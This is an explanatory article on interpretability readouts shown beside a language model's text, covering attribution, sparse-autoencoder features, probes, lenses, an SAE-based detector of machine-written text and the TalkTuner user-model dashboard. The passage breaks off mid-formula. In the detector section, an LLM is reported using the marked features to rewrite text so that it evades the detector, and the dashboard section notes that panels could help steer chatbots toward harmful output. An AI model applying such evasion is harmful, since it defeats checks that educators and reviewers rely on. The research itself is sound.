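# Showing a language model's internal readouts beside its text

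## What a readout measures and where it attaches to the text

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text; software picks one piece, appends it, and runs the network again. To compute these probabilities, the network first computes many intermediate numbers, which anyone who has the model's weights can record. Interpretability researchers build tools to interpret these numbers. A *readout* is a number, label or phrase that such a tool computes from the model's internal state, or from the model's sensitivity to its input, and shows to a person. An *overlay* puts the readout on the text itself, usually as shading behind the words.

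Some interfaces mark the words in the model's text, some fill a panel beside the conversation, some translate internal states into words, and some draw the computation as a graph. Their makers hope to show people what the text leaves out. Critics doubt that readers understand the marks, or that a state spread across a whole network belongs to any single word. To follow this argument, readers need to know what the number behind a shaded word measures. That varies much more between tools than the similar shading suggests.

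### From text to a grid of activations

A model first splits its input into *tokens*, each a word or a piece of one from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A layer adds to a vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update at layer $l$ as

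$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

The attention step moves information between positions in the text, and the feed-forward step works on each position separately. The vector of numbers that the model computes at a given layer and token position is called an *activation*, written $h$. After the last layer, the model multiplies this vector by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, to get one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and sampling draws the next token at random according to these probabilities.

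In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) built a viewer around the grid that these vectors form, with one column per token and one row per layer. They tested it on Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model from Google with 34 layers and 2,560 numbers in each cell. Nearly every readout comes from a cell or group of cells in this grid.

At position $i$, each attention head (one of several parallel units in the attention step) gathers information only from positions up to and including $i$ (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). A cell in the grid can therefore reflect any of the text up to and including its own token, but nothing later. The model also finishes computing a column before the software samples the next token, so the choice of that token doesn't affect a readout from the column.

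The column above a word holds what the model computed after receiving that word, and its top cell predicts the next word. The model produced the word itself from the state one column to the left, so a designer who wants to shade a word in the model's reply according to what led to it needs to use the number from that earlier column.

### Four quantities and their formulas

An *attribution score* estimates how much one part of the input, or one internal component, contributed to an output. Let $F$ be the logit of the token that the model produced. The bluntest procedure is deletion: take out the word at position $i$, run the model again and record how far $F$ falls. That costs a run for every word. Gradients give a cheaper estimate,

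$$\text{score}_i = \nabla_{x_i} F \cdot x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the input vector of token $i$ and the gradient $\nabla_{x_i} F$ is the rate at which $F$ changes as that vector changes. Multiplying the two extends the local slope all the way to the vector's removal. The estimate goes wrong where $F$ has flattened out, because a word can be decisive even though small changes to it alter nothing. Integrated gradients, a method that many overlays use, starts instead from a neutral baseline input $\tilde{x}$, moves in small steps to the real one and averages the slope on the way:

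$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} F\big(\tilde{x} + \alpha (x - \tilde{x})\big)\, d\alpha$$

These scores add up to the difference between $F$ on the real input and $F$ on the baseline, so each word gets a share of a known total, although the analyst has to choose the baseline. Showing an attribution score amounts to claiming that a word mattered to the output, without explaining why. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, make this criticism of earlier work on detectors of machine-written text, where word-by-word importance scores did not explain why a given word was predictive.

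The other three quantities come from the activations themselves. A single entry in an activation rarely means one thing: Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common hypothesis is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons, by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that tries to recover those directions. It has an encoder and a decoder:

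$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation $h$ into a longer list $a$, using ReLU to set negative values to zero, and the decoder uses $a$ to produce $\hat{h}$, an approximation of $h$. Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity in $a$, so the SAE learns to describe each activation with a few active entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a *feature*. Its value in $a$ measures how strongly it is active, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Zhang and colleagues report that dictionaries are usually 16 to 128 times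 the width of the model's vectors.

A feature appears on screen with a *feature label*, a short description usually written by another language model. *ConceptViz* (2025) presents an interface that records a chosen feature's strength at each token of the user's text. A high value means that a pattern is present at that token, in the layer the SAE was trained on. It doesn't establish whether features are the right units for describing a network.

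A *probe* starts from a property that a person has chosen in advance. The researcher runs labelled texts through the model, records the activations and fits a simple classifier to them, typically $\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(W_P h)$, while the model itself stays fixed. If the classifier does well on new text, one can predict the property from the activation. A *trait score* needs even less machinery. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the recipe under the name of persona vectors: collect two groups of responses that differ in a trait such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction $d$. After scaling it to length 1, written $\hat{d}$, one scores any later activation by projecting it onto that direction:

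$$\text{score} = h \cdot \hat{d} = h_1 \hat{d}_1 + h_2 \hat{d}_2 + \dots$$

In a made-up example where the activation has only three numbers, $h = (3, 1, 2)$, and the direction is $\hat{d} = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$, the score is $1.8 + 0 + 1.6 = 3.4$. Whether 3.4 is high depends on the scale the designer sets.

A *lens* converts an intermediate activation into words from the model's vocabulary. The logit lens does this by skipping the remaining layers: it applies the unembedding matrix, which belongs at the top of the model, to a cell lower down, and so gives the words that the model would predict if it stopped there. That works only as far as the lower layers encode information in the same way as the last one. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced a correction, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They measured how a small change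 to an activation at layer $\ell$ shifts the final layer at the same and all later positions, averaged this over positions and a thousand prompts to get one matrix $J_\ell$ per layer, and put that matrix in place of the layers that the lens skips:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell\, h)\big)$$

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling of the vector. The words at the top of the resulting list are the ones this activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later, on average across contexts. Showing one of these words amounts to claiming that the activation represents it. The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The basic method also finds only concepts that fit in a single token.

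Nearly all of these formulas reduce to a dot product between a vector from the model and a direction, and they differ in where the direction comes from. Gradient attribution uses the slope of one particular output, a probe uses a direction learned from human labels, and a trait score uses the difference between two sets of responses. An SAE learns its directions by compressing activations, without any target concept specified in advance. A lens takes its directions from the model's own output table. Because the directions differ, these tools can highlight different words in the same sentence even when each is working correctly.

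### One sentence, four pictures

Suppose a user writes "I wrote this poem for Mum." and the model's reply begins with "Lovely". All the numbers and lens words in the table below are invented, as is the feature labelled "family members".

| Token | Attribution to "Lovely" | Feature "family members" | Sycophancy score | Top word under a lens, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | am |
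| wrote | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | book |
| this | 0.0 | 0 | 0.1 | letter |
| poem | 1.7 | 0 | 0.9 | verse |
| for | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | gift |
| Mum | 1.3 | 6.4 | 1.5 | mother |
| . | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.3 | praise |

An attribution overlay would shade "poem" most heavily, then "Mum". Its scores sum to 4.0, so the logit of "Lovely" is 4.0 higher on this sentence than on the baseline. The feature overlay would shade "Mum" and leave the rest of the sentence almost blank. The sycophancy overlay would darken towards the end and peak on the full stop, because only the column above the full stop has access to the whole sentence. The lens would add words that are not in the text.

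If the last word changes, so that the user writes "I wrote this poem for homework," the feature value, the sycophancy score and the lens word stay the same for every token from "I" to "for", because the model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. The attribution scores may change for any token, because they measure how an output depended on each word, and the output depends on the full sentence. If the reply changes, "poem" could get a different attribution score even though its activation is the same.

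A figure in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison on real output. It shows a passage from a model called Steerling with integrated-gradients shading over the prompt, a ranked list of internal concepts beside the passage, and a list of the training passages most similar to it.

### Present in the activation, or used by the model

The last three columns of the table concern presence. Even if the "family members" feature is active on "Mum", that doesn't show it made the model say "Lovely". A later layer may cancel it, or no later layer may use it for this reply. Zhang and colleagues write of probes that "decodability is not causality", and they class both lens readings and plain activation strengths as correlational evidence. Gradient scores rate higher for causal strength ("moderate") because they estimate an effect on the output. These are still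 local estimates of what a change would do, and nothing is actually changed to test them.

The stronger test is to change something. An *intervention* replaces an internal value $o$ with another value $\tilde{o}$, lets the model recompute everything downstream, and measures the difference in the output:

$$\Delta F = F\big(\text{do}(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})\big) - F(o)$$

The new value may be zero or an average (ablation), or a value recorded while the model processed a different text (patching). For an SAE feature, *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes raising or lowering the feature's value, running the decoder, putting the rebuilt activation into the model in place of the original, and watching the response. In the invented example, this would mean setting "family members" to zero on "Mum". If the probability of "Lovely" then went from 40%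 to 39%, the feature was present but hardly affected that word. If it went to 10%, the overlay had marked something the model used.

Zahedi and colleagues ran this kind of test on Gemma-3-4B-it, using the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". Under the Jacobian lens, "Texas" ranks highly in the column above "Dallas" from layer 6 and in the last column, above "is", from layer 23, so a heatmap shows the same word in both places. The researchers then removed the part of the activation that lay along the direction for "Texas" and added a larger amount along the direction for "California". At "Dallas", layer 21, this edit changed the answer to "Sacramento". In the last column, it changed the answer to "California", the state rather than its capital. Across 40 pairs of American cities, the edit at the city token gave the new state's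 capital 92% of the time, while the edit at the last token gave it at most 8% of the time at any layer. Random edits never did. So the model computed the capital from the "Texas" at the city token, and the "Texas" in the last column was readable but contributed little to that computation. The test covered only one small model and one form of question.

SAE features show a similar split. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives each feature an input score, for how well the text that activates it matches the words associated with it, and an output score, for how well those words match its effect on what the model writes. Features with high input scores were relatively poor for steering the model, even when they looked relevant to the concept. An overlay shows where a feature is active, so it will tend to favour features with high input scores.

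A blank readout can also mislead. Zahedi and colleagues tried to swap words in antonym and translation tasks. Editing along lens directions worked at most 7% of the time, but pasting in the whole cell from a prompt with the new word worked 80 to 88% of the time. The cell held the information and the model used it, even though the lens, which averages over contexts, mostly returned formatting tokens there.

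Each intervention requires a new run of the model, and forcing an activation to a value it would not normally take can produce effects that are weak evidence of how the model ordinarily works. Most displays therefore show readouts that nobody has tested on the text beside them.

To interpret any readout, a viewer needs to know where in the text and where in the model it comes from. Shading shows the place in the text by its position, though the one-column offset can make that position wrong. The layer is usually given in a caption or a setting, because the colour behind a word can show only one layer or a blend of several. Both facts were needed in the Dallas case, because "Texas" in the city's column at layer 21 contributed to the answer and "Texas" in the last column at layer 25 did not.

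## The case for marking the words themselves

A reader can check a mark on a word against the word itself. If a panel shows a high flattery score for a reply, the reader must either trust the number or search the reply for its cause. If "brilliant" and "visionary" are shaded, the reader can judge whether those words flatter anyone and look for flattery that isn't shaded. Someone with access to the model can also rewrite the marked phrase, run the model again and see whether the readout changes.

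Marking the words matters most when a readout has consequences for the person who wrote the text. Schools and conferences use detectors of machine-written text to flag essays and peer reviews. Dugan and colleagues designed their detector so that an instructor or reviewer could see the basis for a verdict. A student can dispute the claim that a particular phrase shows an essay was machine-written much more easily than a score of "89% likely AI".

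The check works only if the reader knows what the mark stands for, and early overlays gave little help with that. Attention heat maps, which spread with neural machine translation in the mid-2010s, shade each input word by the weight an attention head puts on its position. Saliency maps shade each word by a gradient score. Feature dashboards add a label and other texts that activate the same feature, which the reader can compare with the marked word.

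### One feature or one text

In 2022 Neel Nanda released Neuroscope, a website that showed the texts that most activated each neuron in a range of models. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) credit it as the main inspiration for their own viewer. Bricken and colleagues built a similar but much fuller display for SAE features in October 2023. Each dashboard describes one feature. It shows snippets from across the feature's range of activation strengths, with an orange background on the tokens where the feature is active, and lists the output words it makes more likely.

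To find those output words, the researchers multiplied the feature's direction by the layer's output weights and then by the unembedding matrix. Their model had only one layer, so little else could alter the feature's effect on the output. In a deeper model, the same calculation skips the later layers, as the logit lens does, and is less accurate. Readers can use the list of words as a second check on the feature's label. For example, one feature is active on Arabic script, and the tokens it promotes most are Arabic characters and pieces of them. If it had promoted Korean instead, the label "Arabic script" would look doubtful.

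The snippets also have underlines, which show how the probability of each token changed when the researchers set the feature to zero throughout the snippet. Blue marks a token that became less likely, and red marks one that became more likely. If a feature is active on the second word of a phrase and helps the model predict the third, the second word gets the orange background and the third gets a blue underline. The reader can see both where the feature was active and which word it affected, which a single shade cannot show.

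A feature-first page like this suits a researcher who wants to know what a feature responds to. Someone examining a particular reply needs a text-first page, which shows every feature active on each token of one text. Bricken and colleagues published such a view for 25 texts. The same passage can look quite different on the two pages. In a set of random examples, the main Arabic feature was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", which looks like a mistake when only that feature is shown. Showing all active features reveals that another Arabic feature is active on exactly those tokens.

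Neuronpedia, an open-source website that hosts readouts for dozens of models, now offers both routes. A user can open a single feature's dashboard, which shows the examples that activate it most strongly, its top output words and how often it is active, and has a box for testing new text. The user can also run a text through a model and see which features respond most. This search covers more than 50 million features and other directions, and also accepts a description in words. The site's other tools include steering (changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its activations), attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens.

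### Turning a number into a shade

Suppose a feature reaches 0.4 on one word, its highest value anywhere in the text. Across a large corpus, the same feature has reached 8. The designer has to divide by one maximum or the other:

$$\frac{0.4}{0.4} = 100\% \qquad\qquad \frac{0.4}{8} = 5\%$$

Scaling the shading to the text makes the word fully dark, while scaling it to the corpus gives 5% shading, which is almost invisible on a white page.

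Scaling to the corpus is usually the safer choice, because labels describe weak activations poorly. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens Bricken and colleagues used. It accounts for 98% of the tokens where the Arabic feature's activation exceeds 5, but only 25% of those where the feature is barely active. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) shows the same pattern in a model that sorts news articles. One feature activates most strongly on words about nuclear weapons, and more weakly on "troops", "threat" and other words about international conflict. An overlay scaled to the text could shade "troops" as dark as "bombs" and label it "nuclear weapons".

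A corpus maximum also has a weakness, because it depends on a single token. If one unusual token reached 80, every ordinary strong activation of 8 would be shaded at only 10%. Dividing by a high percentile avoids this. Either way, each feature needs its own divisor. Dugan and colleagues found that peak values differ between features by several orders of magnitude, so a text-first page with one raw scale would show the few features with the highest peaks and hide the rest. Scaling also affects what people take a dark word to mean, regardless of the legend.

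A threshold decides which words are coloured. What counts as active depends on how the SAE works. Kerrigan and colleagues' SAE keeps exactly 8 of its 6,144 features active on every token, so a threshold of zero would put eight marks even on each "the". When Dugan and colleagues prepare examples for the model that writes their labels, they highlight only tokens above 10% of the feature's maximum. For the feature in the example, that threshold is 0.8, so the word at 0.4 would stay unmarked, and the label would describe other, stronger activations.

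SAE feature activations are never negative, so shades of one colour can show their strength. Attribution scores and contributions to a verdict can be positive or negative, so they need two colours with a neutral midpoint. Even then, when two features on the same word push in opposite directions, adding them can leave the word blank although both are strong, and showing only the stronger one hides the other.

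Tokens often end in the middle of a word, so a mark may cover only part of it. In one of Dugan and colleagues' examples, a mark covers "valu" but not "ably". Even a single Arabic letter may take two tokens, and the main Arabic feature is typically active only on the last, while a different feature is active on the first. A designer who wants to mark whole words has to combine the scores of their tokens. The designer can sum integrated-gradients scores, because they are shares of a total. For feature strengths, the maximum makes more sense, because a sum would darken long words just for having more tokens.

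Showing more features makes the display more complete but harder to read. When training their classifier, Dugan and colleagues chose a penalty that left 30 to 100 contributing features in a typical document, few enough to list.

### Writing a label and scoring it

To label a feature, Dugan and colleagues group documents by the feature's highest value in each, with an extra group for documents where it is inactive. They sample ten documents, crop each to about 20 tokens on either side of the peak, and put brackets around the highlighted tokens. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, uses these snippets to write a description of at most 20 words.

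To score the label, they give the same model the description and 50 documents and ask it to guess which strength group each document came from. The score is the Spearman correlation between the guesses and the true groups. This compares two rankings: 1 means they agree completely, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other. In a made-up case with five documents whose true groups are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, guesses of 0, 2, 1, 3 and 4 swap one neighbouring pair. With $d$ as the difference in rank for each document and $n$ as the number of documents, the score is

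$$1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9$$

The brackets stay in place during this test, and they surround a random token if the feature is inactive. The scoring model has to judge whether the marked words fit the label, much as someone reading an overlay does, but it doesn't have to find the words. Bricken and colleagues set a harder task in 2023. Their labelling model, Claude, had to use the label alone to predict the feature's strength on every token of 60 unseen nine-token snippets, or 540 predictions per feature. They also asked it which output words a feature would promote, and it chose correctly 74% of the time for features and 58% for single neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

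A label's score measures only how well the label predicts a feature's activity on sampled text. A label can score well and still cover cases where the feature stays inactive.

### A detector that shows its evidence

The detector that Dugan and colleagues published in October 2026 puts these parts together. They started from Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, and fine-tuned it to tell human from machine-written text. They then trained SAEs on the activations of four of its layers, with 16,384 features per layer, labelled the features, and discarded those whose label scored below a cutoff. In the main experiments the cutoff is 0.7. For each remaining feature, the detector keeps only its highest value in the document, and a logistic regression adds up the results:

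$$\text{logit} = b + \sum_i w_i\, m_i \max_t a_{i,t}$$

Here $a_{i,t}$ is the strength of feature $i$ at token $t$, $m_i$ is 1 if the label passed the cutoff and 0 if it failed, $w_i$ is a learned weight, and $b$ is a constant. A positive total means "AI". Training penalises non-zero weights, so most features drop out of the sum.

They also built two versions on Gemma without the fine-tuning, one with ready-made SAEs and the other with SAEs trained further on the detection texts. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged texts that are machine-written with the share of machine-written texts that get flagged. COLING and RAID are public collections of human and machine text. The detectors trained on one part of COLING, and the "familiar" column shows their scores on held-out documents from the same sources.

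| Detector | COLING, familiar: no cutoff / 0.7 | COLING, new sources: no cutoff / 0.7 | RAID: no cutoff / 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, SAEs trained on it | 97.5 / 96.8 | 76.1 / 75.4 | 92.5 / 93.2 |
| Original model, further-trained SAEs | 92.6 / 91.0 | 92.2 / 92.2 | 91.8 / 91.7 |
| Original model, ready-made SAEs | 91.4 / 89.4 | 88.9 / 80.9 | 92.3 / 89.8 |
| Fine-tuned model alone, no features | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
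| Grammar and punctuation counts | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |

Readable labels barely reduced performance when the SAEs were trained on the detection texts, but the ready-made SAEs lost eight points on new sources. At a setting that wrongly flags 5% of human texts, the version with ready-made SAEs caught 81.8% of machine texts without the cutoff and 61.3% with it, a serious loss for anyone using it to police essays. The strongest detector on new COLING sources uses the original model, so its marks explain a new classifier rather than the fine-tuned one the project set out to explain.

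The user pastes a text into the interface's main window. A column on the right shows the verdict and a card for each of the most influential features, grouped into AI and human. Each card shows the label, its score, the feature's contribution to the logit, and how often the feature occurred in human and in AI training texts. The interface shades the words in proportion to the feature's strength. Hovering over a card hides every other feature's marks, and hovering over a marked word opens a longer description with keywords. The user can also move the cutoff and run the text again.

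In one worked example, marking the words in place reveals a misleading feature label. A detector with a stricter cutoff of 0.85 gives an 89% probability of AI to a Llama model's answer about a newborn's blood tests. One feature contributes 2.10 of the final logit of 2.14, and without it the probability would be about 51%. Its label describes stock phrases that AI models use "when declining personal questions". The answer declines nothing, so a reader with only the card would get a false picture of the text. The marks fall on "Please note that" and a comma, which lets the reader see that the label doesn't fit and that the verdict depends on a stock disclaimer.

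The marks are less complete than they look. In another example, a review by GPT-4o, the display names seven features that push the score towards AI and combines 15 more into a single line. Those 15 supply 0.88 of the 2.22 points of AI evidence, but the display doesn't colour words that only they respond to. Repeated words can also mislead, because only a feature's strongest occurrence counts. If "thorough" appears four times, all four may be shaded, but deleting three could leave the score unchanged. And since the interface shades words by how strongly a feature responds, a feature with a tiny weight can produce a dark word. For the examples in their paper, the researchers instead shaded by strength times weight, with red for AI and blue for human.

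To test whether the named features drive the verdict, Dugan and colleagues had Gemini rewrite documents to remove one feature at a time. With the cutoff in place, the change in the detector's logit correlated strongly with the feature's stated contribution for peer reviews (0.80 to 0.81) and moderately for general text (0.41 to 0.62). They then gave Gemini the feature list and the marked passages of machine-written documents and let it edit for up to three rounds. On general text, this changed 53 to 63% of the "AI" verdicts to "human", compared with 5 to 9% for a plain request to make the text sound human. This is good evidence that the marks show what the detector uses, but it also means that an accurate overlay shows people how to evade the detector.

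The overlay also helps people judge the detector. One feature that pointed to GPT-4o reviews responds to double colons after bold headings, and it occurred in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 by GPT-4o. People should decide whether a punctuation habit counts against an author, and they can only raise the question if they can see the colons marked. Dugan and colleagues report no trial of the interface with instructors or reviewers.

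### Finding features that go with mistakes

SAEfarer, a feature-first tool that Kerrigan and colleagues released in September 2026, also applies SAEs to a text classifier, but it is for people who build such models. The classifier sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. For each feature, SAEfarer shows example snippets with a coloured line under the tokens, a table of predicted against true topics for the articles that activate the feature, and a box for trying new text.

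Its main addition is a way to choose among 6,144 features. The user picks a predicted topic and a true topic, such as business and science, and the tool ranks features by how often the articles that activate them were misclassified in exactly that way. An article counts if even one token activates the feature, however weakly. The ranking therefore weights weak, noisy activations the same as the strongest ones, and it shows only correlation.

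Five doctoral students who work on interpretability tried SAEfarer for 30 minutes each, after a tutorial. Their usability ratings averaged 79 out of 100, but most of them wanted to see all the features active on a given text on a text-first page, which SAEfarer lacks. They also wanted whole articles, because without them they could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or the article had the wrong topic label. Short snippets can make the marks hard to check. A user who copies a snippet into the test box may get different activations, because words outside the snippet influenced the original ones. An overlay on the full text avoids this problem.

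### Four cases in one colour

Some readouts don't fit on a colour scale at all. GLUScope, which Gerstner and Schütze released in February 2026, displays individual neurons instead of SAE features. In many recent models, a neuron computes two numbers from its input and multiplies them after passing one through a function called Swish:

$$\text{output} = \text{Swish}(x_{\text{gate}}) \cdot x_{\text{in}}, \qquad \text{Swish}(x) = \frac{x}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

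Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into small negative ones. The two inputs have four possible sign combinations, but the output has only two signs. The output is about 0.81 both when $x_{\text{gate}} = 2$ and $x_{\text{in}} = 0.46$ and when $x_{\text{gate}} = -1$ and $x_{\text{in}} = -3$. An overlay would give both words the same shade, even though both inputs are positive for one word and negative for the other.

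Gerstner and Schütze show why this matters with a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model. The neuron's output weights point towards the word "again". In 67.7% of cases its gate is positive and its input is negative, and the strongest examples of this state come before adverbs such as "meanwhile" and "instead". They found no pattern when both are positive. When both are negative, as in 17.3% of cases, the strongest examples are places where "again" would fit, such as after "once".

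Those readable cases never exceed 1.58, while the neuron's output reaches 3.48 and −5.12 in other states. A page that ranks examples by size would leave them out, and shading scaled to the corpus would make them pale. Readers who followed the advice to distrust weak activations would miss this neuron's clearest pattern. GLUScope instead shows the frequency and examples of each combination separately, and colours only the tokens where that combination occurred. It records four quantities per combination and shows 16 texts for each, so a single neuron's page can run to 256 examples.

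## The case for a summary panel beside the conversation

A summary panel sits beside the conversation and shows a few readouts about the exchange as a whole, which change as the conversation goes on. It is meant for people such as someone asking a chatbot for travel advice, who doesn't have time to study 256 examples of one neuron at work, as a researcher might. What this person most wants to know may concern the whole conversation rather than a single word, such as whether the advice assumes a much younger traveller.

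Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *The System Model and the User Model*, argued for such panels by comparing chatbots with other machines. Cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers because people use a machine more safely when they can see its state. The touchscreen in a Tesla shows the lanes, cars and pedestrians that the software has detected, so the driver can see what it has missed. Tesla's engineers deliberately built that picture of the road, but Viégas and Wattenberg conjecture that a network trained only to continue text also forms readable representations of the world. They suggest permanently displaying two of these. The *User Model* is the network's representation of the person it is talking to. The *System Model* is its representation of itself, which they define loosely to include anything that bears on its overall behaviour, such as whether it is writing fact or fiction.

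Portuguese speakers usually have to choose a gender for the person they address, so a chatbot's replies in Portuguese can reveal part of its User Model. In one conversation, ChatGPT used masculine forms for the user, even when she asked for help choosing formal clothes, and switched to feminine forms when she mentioned a dress. In English, the same guess could affect the advice without showing in the grammar. A 53-year-old in London would want to know if fashion tips were meant for a teenager in Cleveland, and knowing would matter even more if the advice were medical or legal.

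One objection is that users can simply ask the chatbot. Viégas and Wattenberg answer that a system may hold information it cannot or will not put into words, and that people read each other's faces as well as listening. A deeper objection is that a language model may be only a mass of statistics, with no such representations to display. They grant that this is possible, but their proposal requires only a few quantities that researchers can compute from the activations and that affect the model's behaviour in general, not a full picture of the world inside the network. In 2023 they had no specific evidence that any large system contained a model of itself or of its user, and they called the argument "tentative and untested".

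### Choosing the instruments

A large model could supply far more readings than a screen can hold, and Viégas and Wattenberg expect that only long experience with users will show which ones help. Accuracy isn't enough to justify a gauge, because some programmers would be insulted to see a coding assistant's estimate of their skill even if it were correct. Readings related to safety should stand out, like a car's low-fuel light. Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a sign that the system is judging the user harshly, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot told someone, "You have not been a good user." Sudden changes also deserve attention, and their mock-up uses an orange highlight when the system switches from fact to fiction.

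They recommend plain dials and bars because a cartoon face would suggest much more about the system than one number supports, and an old-fashioned gauge reminds people that they are dealing with a machine. They also defend showing readings that waver. When a Tesla waits at a traffic light, the cars on its screen sometimes jump between lanes, which shows the driver that the software's reading of its surroundings is uncertain. A panel that flips between "adult" and "child" could likewise prompt a user to state their age. This works if the model's own representation is unstable, but a faulty instrument would make the display flicker in the same way, and the user couldn't tell the difference.

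A panel could also help someone push a chatbot towards harmful output, by showing which messages bring it closer. Viégas and Wattenberg accept this risk and compare the panel to a speedometer, which tempts some drivers to see how fast the car will go. They think the panel would help if a model ever worked against its user, because the user would have information that the model may lack. This advantage shrinks if the user types the readings into the chat, so they suggest a social norm against doing so.

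*Dashboards for AI* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025), an updated version of the essay, extends the argument from watching chatbots to controlling and regulating them. Aircraft became safer and easier to control once pilots had an altimeter and an artificial horizon, and speed limits are practical only because cars have speedometers. Common measurements for chatbots might let society set similar limits.

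### How TalkTuner reads the user

Chen, Wu and colleagues, including Viégas and Wattenberg, built TalkTuner, a working panel for the User Model (*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, 2024). The panel covers the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and it runs on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta.

Training a probe for these attributes requires conversations in which the user's attributes are known. The team found no suitable collection, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write both sides of 13,900 conversations, averaging 7.5 turns. Each instruction gave the imaginary user one attribute, such as being male, and asked for a conversation that reflected it. Age had four categories, education and socioeconomic status had three each, and gender had two. The team dropped a non-binary category because the generated conversations confused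 gender identity with sexual orientation. To check the labels, the team had GPT-4 guess the attributes from the finished conversations. It agreed with the assigned label for 88% of the age conversations, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it usually couldn't judge education unless the text stated it.

To take a reading, the software adds a sentence after the user's latest message: "I think the [attribute] of this user is". It fills in the attribute, runs the model over the extended text and records the activation at the final "is". The model's next word ought to be an answer, so the column above "is" should gather whatever the conversation has revealed about that attribute. For each category, a probe turns this activation $x$ into a number between 0 and 1,

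$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where the weights $\theta$ come from training the probe to separate one category from all the others. The researchers trained separate probes for every layer, using 80% of the conversations, and tested them on the rest.

The reading comes from a column in the added sentence, which the user never sees, so a designer couldn't display it as shading on the visible text. The model writes its reply without the added sentence, so that column doesn't affect the reply. The reading shows what the model can supply about the user when a sentence requires it. The researchers separately tested whether the same information shaped the reply, using a second set of probes.

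These *control probes* use the last token of the user's own message, which the model does process before replying. The table compares both kinds of probe with the simplest alternative, asking the chatbot. The last two rows show how often steering along each probe's direction changed the answer as intended.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading probe, best accuracy | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
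| Control probe, best accuracy | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Asking the chatbot in a user message | 48% | 10% | 60% | 41% |
| Steering success, reading-probe direction | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Steering success, control-probe direction | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The row for asking the chatbot supports the claim that conversation alone is not enough. When the team asked the chatbot for the user's gender, it declined to guess in 88% of conversations. In one such case, they applied the logit lens and found the correct gender in the middle layers, but the last two layers replaced it. Forcing the chatbot to begin its answer with the hidden sentence raised accuracy on gender to 86%, but accuracy on education fell to 45%.

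The probes' accuracy needs more caution because the labels record which kind of person a language model was told to portray. A probe can therefore score well by learning how language models portray women or poor people. To test the probes on human writing, the team gave the model five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was known. Balanced accuracy, the average of the scores for men and for women, was 85% for the reading probe and 70% for the control probe, where guessing would give 50%. This suggests that the reading probe detects real information about gender, but the other three attributes had no comparable test.

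### Confidence bars and controls

TalkTuner puts the chat on the right and the panel on the left. Each attribute has one line, which shows the most likely category and a confidence bar from 0 to 100%. Users can click to see the other categories. Every attribute starts as "unknown", and a notice appears when a reading changes. A user who sees a bar at 90% may expect the guess to be correct nine times out of ten, but that holds only if the probe's confidence matches its accuracy on that user's kind of conversation.

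Small arrows beside each bar let the user pin a category at 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then writes its answer again. To do this, the software adds a multiple of the control probe's direction $\hat{v}$ to the activation,

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + N\hat{v}$$

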